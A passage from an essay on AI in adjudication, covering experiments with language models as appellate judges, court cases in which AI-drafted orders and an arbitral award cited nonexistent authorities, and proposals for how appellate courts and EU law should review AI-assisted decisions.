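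The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the low scores are weak evidence about current systems. The tests would have the same problems with newer models, because a stronger model would also be better at guessing the result from facts the appellate court selected.

### The better advocate

A good judge listens to arguments but doesn't simply rule for the side with the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) examine how models handle this tension. They chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, and they took this as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and main arguments of the English and Irish cases, and the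 American summaries came from an earlier study.

Some models then acted as advocates and wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and others acted as judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge model rules for a tenant 70 per cent of the time when she has the stronger advocate and 40 per cent when her landlord does. The facts and the law are the same, so the 30-point difference comes from the advocates. Suttle and Lillis also varied the order of the arguments and compared the influence of legal content with that of style.

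In the experiment, how persuadable a model appeared depended on whether two opposing advocates addressed it or only one. Most earlier research on persuading models used a single speaker, so it may be a poor guide to how models would behave in court. Because the 15 cases have no agreed answers, the experiment can show that an advocate changed a model's decision, but not that the change was a mistake.

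GPT-4o's resistance to sympathy would be less useful if skilful writing could sway its decisions. In Hübert's model of appeals, a party who can afford a better appeal gains an advantage even when the trial judge is unbiased. An appellate reviewer easily swayed by good advocacy would increase that advantage. If style mattered more than legal content, even a party with a weak case could benefit.

### Errors that nobody raised

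Appellate judges usually consider only the complaints that lawyers raise, so a serious mistake can survive because nobody noticed it. Software that found such mistakes could be more valuable than software that decided known disputes, but none of these experiments measured that ability. In the war-crimes appeal, the reader learned exactly what the dispute was from the briefs.

*AppellateGen* comes closer, because the models don't receive the losing party's complaints and have to work out what might be wrong themselves. But a model scores well by agreeing with the appellate court, so it would lose marks for reporting a real mistake that the lawyers and judges had all missed.

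Spamann and Klöhn ran a small test of this kind by accident. In the *Šainović* versions, the prosecution wrote in its brief that the tribunal had "expressly required" specific direction, when the tribunal had rejected that requirement. The brief quoted the correct ruling shortly afterwards, and the slip doesn't seem to have misled anyone, but none of the 18 judges who received the brief mentioned it in their reasons. Two of them, however, voted to reverse on a ground that Horvat's lawyers had not argued. They thought his help had too little effect on the crimes, although nobody had disputed that the effect was substantial.

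Researchers could easily test whether an AI notices errors that the parties haven't raised. They could take the record of Martin Hale's robbery trial, keep the jury instruction that omitted force or intimidation, and write briefs that challenge only the refused postponement. They would also need records with no hidden mistake, because an AI that reported errors everywhere would catch every real one without being useful. The Social Security Administration's Insight software already looks for mistakes unprompted, but only the kinds its designers specified.

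### Telling a model to defer

None of these experiments was designed to test whether a model can apply a deferential standard of review. The war-crimes appeal raised a question of law, which American appellate judges decide afresh, and the instructions did not mention a standard. One judge still wrote that, because time was so short, "deference must be given to the trial courts findings". Chinese appellate courts can re-examine the facts and accept new evidence. The Polish Chamber hears disputes first, so it has no earlier court to defer to.

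This is a large gap, because a model that is good at finding the best answer might be bad at letting a different one stand. To check, researchers could write two versions of the same trial record, identical except that the judge finds for the employee in one and for the employer in the other. They could then tell the model to use either de novo or clear-error review. A model that understood both standards would produce this pattern:

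| Evidence in the record | Under de novo review | Under clear-error review |
|---|---|---|
| Supports either finding | Affirms one version and reverses the other | Affirms both versions |
| Overwhelmingly supports one side | Affirms one version and reverses the other | Affirms one version and reverses the other |

The first row corresponds to *Anderson*, and the second is needed to detect a model that affirms everything. If a model affirmed both versions under de novo review, it would be favoring whoever won at trial, as the students in Edwards's experiment did.

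It is hard to predict how well a model would apply a standard of review. GPT-4o still ignored sympathy after Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, so an instruction alone may not change how a model decides. But GPT-4o ignored sympathy because it treated it as legally irrelevant, whereas standards of review are part of the law and appear throughout published opinions. A model could easily learn from those opinions to recite the clear-error standard and still decide the case afresh, which would be detectable only from the pattern of its decisions.

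## How courts should review decisions made with AI

Several judges have already issued rulings drafted or researched with a language model. The known mistakes were mostly crude, such as citations of cases that don't exist, and courts dealt with them under existing rules. Proposals for new rules mostly concern mistakes that would be harder to spot.

### Invented cases in real orders

Nimat Shahid moved to Texas after she and her husband separated. He filed for divorce in Georgia in 2022, notified her only by publishing a notice, and got his decree. She asked the trial court to reopen the case because he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. The judge refused, in an order that cited two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted the order.

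Shahid pointed this out on appeal. According to the Georgia Court of Appeals' opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Lynch's brief ignored the point and cited 15 cases, 11 of them fictitious or irrelevant. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and Georgia's appellate judges normally presume in that situation that the trial judge got the evidence right. The court held that the invented cases in the order rebutted the presumption and left it unable to review the ruling meaningfully. It vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order.

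In a 2026 murder case, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the Georgia Supreme Court reviewed a trial judge's order denying Payne a new trial. Payne was serving life plus 13 years, and a prosecutor had largely written the order. The justices questioned the prosecutor at oral argument about the order's citations, then listed nine that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor admitted using AI without checking the results, and identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs. The justices suspended her from practising before them for six months. They vacated the order without deciding whether Payne deserved a new trial, and barred lawyers for either side from drafting the replacement.

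Two federal trial judges corrected their own orders in 2025. One of them, Judge Neals of New Jersey, explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had broken his rules by using ChatGPT for research on a securities case (Neals, 2025). An early draft then went onto the public docket by mistake. He withdrew it about three weeks later, after the defence lawyers wrote to him about the errors.

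In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate paused a state law banning diversity programmes in public schools, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the statute and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the record, according to Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to prepare a draft, which someone posted before the usual checks. The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and he replaced the order three days after issuing it. He now has a second clerk review every draft, with printed copies of all the cases it cites.

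In three of these four cases the opposing side found the errors, and in the fourth the appellate judges did. All of the errors were easy to verify, since anyone with a legal database and the court file can check whether a case or witness exists. The same check wouldn't reveal that a model had given too little weight to one witness's evidence, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often, or how badly, AI has affected rulings.

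Wingate also wrote that the mistakes did not affect his core legal reasoning or his ultimate judgment. He was in effect claiming harmless error in his own order. Neither Georgia court carried out an ordinary harmless-error analysis by asking whether genuine cases would have supported the same result. Skipping that analysis was easier to justify than it would have been after a full trial, because replacing an order takes much less work than assembling a new jury. Payne's conviction also stayed in place while the trial judge reconsidered.

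### An arbitrator's citations

Courts have less power to correct mistakes in arbitration because the parties choose a private decision-maker and agree to accept the result. A court usually can't correct even an obvious mistake of law. It can set aside the decision, called an award, only on a few grounds, such as a failure to follow the agreed procedure.

A health centre in Montreal claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The contract gave the centre 90 days to send written notice of a dispute, but the centre sent it nearly three years after the authority's final refusal. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as late. He cited an article that nobody could find, along with three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award that did not exist.

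In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court first rejected an argument that the deadline itself was unlawful. He had no power to review Jeanniot's reading of the law, and in any case Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. But he set the award aside because the parties had chosen Jeanniot to decide, and he inferred from the invented authorities that Jeanniot had handed part of that job to software. Under Quebec law a trivial breach of procedure is not enough, so Sheehan also had to consider the effect on the outcome. He found that a significant effect was likely, because the arbitrator's reasoning relied on no other authorities and a more careful check might have led him to reconsider.

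This last step is open to doubt, because a genuine precedent supported the same conclusion as the false ones. Jeanniot also gave a different account to a trade publication, quoted in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). He said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, the citations did not influence his decision, and a court that asked Justice Rutledge's question from *Kotteakos* would call them harmless. Mayer Brown notes that a similar challenge could fail in England, where the losing party must show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently.

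Sheehan added that on an ordinary appeal, such a decision might survive if it contained no legal error. How much a false citation matters therefore depends on the degree of deference. A court that decides the law afresh can look up the real cases, and if they support the result, the false citation does little harm. But when a court may not examine the merits, it can review only the arbitrator's conduct, so evidence that he did not do the work himself becomes decisive.

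Proving that a decision-maker used AI is difficult without such obvious evidence. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man who had lost an arbitration in California complained that the award contained facts from outside the record, including a remark about horror elements on the children's gaming platform Roblox. His lawyer's clerk asked ChatGPT whether AI had written that passage, and it answered that it probably had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case because the sum in dispute was too small for a federal court, and never reached the question about AI. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, Canada's Federal Court has required "clear evidence" before it will fault a decision because an immigration officer used processing software. One applicant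 argued that the officer's reasons for refusing her and her relatives were suspiciously alike. The judge replied that the relatives had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying.

In all these disputes, a person was supposed to decide. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that the Federal Arbitration Act, as now written, does not allow American courts to enforce an award that AI produces with no human involvement. He proposes that Congress amend the Act and provide for informed consent and meaningful judicial review.

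### Deciding everything afresh

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel sees a strong argument for reviewing every part of an AI-assisted ruling de novo, including findings of fact and rulings on evidence. He argues that a human judge can explain how she weighed the evidence, while nobody can look inside a model or inspect the data that shaped it. The usual reasons for deference, such as the trial judge's firsthand view of the witnesses, may not apply if software did the assessing. "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" he asks. He concedes that appeals would take more work and time.

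The rule on findings drafted by a party counts against such a broad proposal. In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court deferred to findings that the winner's lawyer had helped write, because the judge had reached the main conclusions first and then revised the draft. The lawyer had an obvious motive to slant the findings, which a language model normally lacks. If a judge can adopt a partisan lawyer's draft after checking it, she should be able to adopt a model's draft in the same way.

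However, the city's lawyers in *Anderson* knew who had written the draft and could object before the judge issued it. A party usually doesn't know that a judge's staff have used AI, and learns of any mistakes only from the finished ruling. This is a good argument for making judges disclose substantial use of AI, or for letting both sides comment on a draft, but it doesn't show that appellate judges should find the facts themselves.

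Schlegel's rule would also be hard to limit. Neals pointed out that ordinary legal research tools now include AI that users can't avoid, and both his staff and Wingate's check citations with software that contains it. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts building their own generative systems for core judicial work and Chinese systems that draft judgments. If any of these kinds of help removed deference, appeals courts would have to retry the facts in a large share of cases. Huang's study of the immigration surge suggests that overloaded judges reverse less often, so review might not be much closer in practice. Trial judges would also have a reason to hide their use of AI, since they would lose deference by admitting it.

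Schlegel's point about opacity is stronger when the software makes the assessment than when it only drafts. Suppose a judge hears two witnesses, believes the tenant, and uses a model to write up her reasons. The finding is hers, and de novo review would discard what she learned at the hearing. If she instead uploads the transcript and adopts the model's assessment of who was honest, she has added no information that the appellate judges lack, so they have no reason to defer to her as better informed. But they would still be judging honesty from a transcript. Sending the case back for a person to make the finding, as the Georgia courts did with their orders, therefore seems a better remedy than making it themselves.

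Restrepo (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, objects to the "black box" picture and proposes that courts replace it with checks designed around the ways these systems fail. Such a check is simple for citations, but it is less clear what would work for a model's assessment of a witness. Researchers could change details of the transcript that shouldn't affect the model's answer, such as the witnesses' names or the order of their testimony, and see whether the answer changes.

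### When an agency's software finds the facts

A version of this problem arises at agencies, where the fact-finder may not be a judge, or even a person. In *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, Leis (2023) set out to develop a standard for reviewing facts found by an agency's AI in formal adjudication, where agencies decide cases after a trial-like hearing. He wanted a standard that courts could adopt under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs their review of agencies, without waiting for Congress to amend it. According to Leis, this is difficult because courts evaluate the reasoning of an agency's human judges and can't evaluate an AI system's reasoning in the same way.

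Opaque software makes an agency's reasons harder for courts to review than its evidence. Courts can apply the substantial-evidence standard by reading the record, whether a person or a program made the finding. But they must also set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", including those based on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) compares opaque software to pretext, in which an agency's stated reason for a decision is not the real one. For example, software might refuse a man benefits because of his postcode but produce a plausible explanation based on his medical file. The file might well support the refusal, in which case substantial-evidence review would not catch the mistake.

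A workable standard would therefore need evidence about the system as well as the case. An agency might have to show how often the program's findings match those of careful people on a random sample, and whether changing only the postcode changes the result. Judges would also have to resist the program's apparent authority. Calo and Citron report in *The Automated Administrative State* that review of earlier automated systems had limited value, partly because people strongly tend to defer to a computer's findings.

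### Errors too arbitrary to call harmless

In *Harmless AI Error*, the law professor Abdi Aidid (2026) addresses the later question of whether an error mattered. He argues that AI makes different kinds of mistakes from people because its methods have so little in common with human reasoning. A language model, for example, converts words into numbers and back. The resulting errors can be hard to anticipate or even detect, and their technical character may hide a violation of the defendant's constitutional rights. When appellate judges ask whether an error affected a verdict, they rely on a rough understanding of how that kind of error works, such as why a jury might give a confession too much weight. Aidid thinks they have no comparable understanding of AI errors, so they can't reliably tell which ones were harmless.

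He proposes an "AI error threshold" for criminal cases. Courts would apply the ordinary harmless-error analysis to errors below it. They would review arbitrary errors more strictly, with scrutiny similar to that for structural errors, which require reversal whatever their effect.

Suppose the police have a blurred picture of a burglar, and a face-recognition program picks one man out of a million for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Officers put him in a line-up, where the victim identifies him. On appeal, the state concedes that the match was worthless but argues that the victim's identification still proves guilt. The judges can't set the match aside and weigh the remaining evidence, because without the match the man would never have been in the line-up. The Idaho judges made a similar mistake with Christopher Tapp's later admissions.

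But the difficulty in that example comes from how the error spread through the investigation, and an anonymous tip from a spiteful neighbour could have had the same effect. This suggests the most serious objection to Aidid's proposal, which is that an error's effect can be obvious even when its cause is unknown. Although no one can say exactly why a model invented a particular case name, anyone can see what happens to the argument when the name is removed. Courts don't know why an honest witness misremembers the colour of a car either, and they don't treat that mistake as structural. One of Justice Kennedy's reasons in *Weaver* for calling an error structural was that its effects are too hard to measure, but an arbitrary cause doesn't make them so.

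In one respect, AI errors may be easier to assess than errors at trial. Nobody can rerun Ruth Chapman's trial with the same jury and without the prosecutor's comments. But if a program made a decision after receiving a false document, and the agency has kept the same version of the program and its inputs, a researcher can run it a thousand times with the document and a thousand times without it, then compare the decisions. This method fails if a person made the final decision with the program's advice, as would usually happen in a criminal court, or if the vendor has replaced the software. Courts could reasonably put the risk of such failures on the government. If the government used a tool and kept no way to test the effect of the tool's error, it would fail to carry the burden *Chapman* already puts on it to prove constitutional errors harmless.

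### If the AI is more accurate

Schlegel and Aidid both treat AI as a reason for closer review, but the law professor Michael Hasday considers the opposite possibility. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (2025), he writes that American procedure almost always puts accuracy ahead of efficiency, and gives up accuracy only when a slight gain would take disproportionate resources. He thinks people debating AI judges have instead asked whether a cheap machine is "accurate enough". If someone could show that a machine was more accurate than a human judge, there might be no trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

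The standard of review would then matter a great deal, because a reviewer who decides everything afresh replaces the first decision-maker's accuracy with her own. Suppose a program gets 5 cases in 100 wrong and a human judge gets 10 wrong (the numbers are invented). If the judge redecides every case de novo, the result is 10 mistakes instead of 5. If she changes only the decisions that look clearly wrong to her, she might correct 2 of the program's mistakes and reverse 1 correct decision, leaving 4 mistakes. De novo review of AI improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on that kind of question.

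Hasday suggests three ways to show that a machine is more accurate:

- **Consensus.** Everyone involved accepts it, as in baseball, where human umpires miscall about 8 per cent of pitches and even opponents of the machines concede that they do better.
- **Comparison.** The machine predicts the decisions of appellate judges better than the trial judges below them do.
- **Process.** The machine reproduces what a majority of qualified judges would decide.

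When the standard of review is deferential, an appeals court that upholds a finding might have upheld the opposite one too. Matching an appeals court's decisions is therefore informative mainly on questions of law. Even on those questions, a machine trained to match the decisions would learn to repeat the judges' mistakes.

Hasday's argument about process uses the Condorcet jury theorem. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and the judges err independently, a majority is more accurate than any one of them. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority on a panel of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and on a panel of eleven, 75 per cent. Shared assumptions would shrink this gain, as they would for three judges watching the same video of a witness.

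### European rights to a human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still have a human intervene, state her point of view and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. It held that a credit score can count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

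The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used for hiring, public benefits and courts.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest certain solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
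| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

Article 14 was due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it. Article 86 kept its original date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them were also postponed, so people may not be able to make much use of it before December 2027. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, which may help someone contest a decision but does not oblige anyone to change it.

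None of these provisions specifies how wrong a decision must look before the reviewer should change it. Article 14 comes closest, since the person overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. This allows de novo review but does not require it. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In their guidelines on Article 22, Europe's data protection authorities say that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the affected person has supplied. An official who did that would be deciding afresh, but one who upheld every decision that was not obviously absurd could probably also claim to have intervened.

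### Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rights can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. The results for the bail judges, who mostly did worse when they overruled a risk score, are consistent with his argument. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software, and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the front-line official who missed the mistake.

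Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence and decide whether to approve the system.

Green's evidence is strongest against officials who routinely supervise a stream of outputs using only the information available to the software. A right to contest a decision works differently because the person who invokes it often has information that the software lacks. A woman whose benefits stop because a program matched her to someone with the same name can point out the error at once. The lawyers who wrote to Neals and Wingate likewise found mistakes that the judges' staff had let through. This kind of review doesn't help people who can't tell that anything went wrong or who give up.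 Green's demand for prior testing would protect them better.

An institution's own testing can also fail, as the flattering accuracy figures from the Board of Veterans' Appeals showed. Outsiders would therefore need access to the data behind any test that Green's proposal required.
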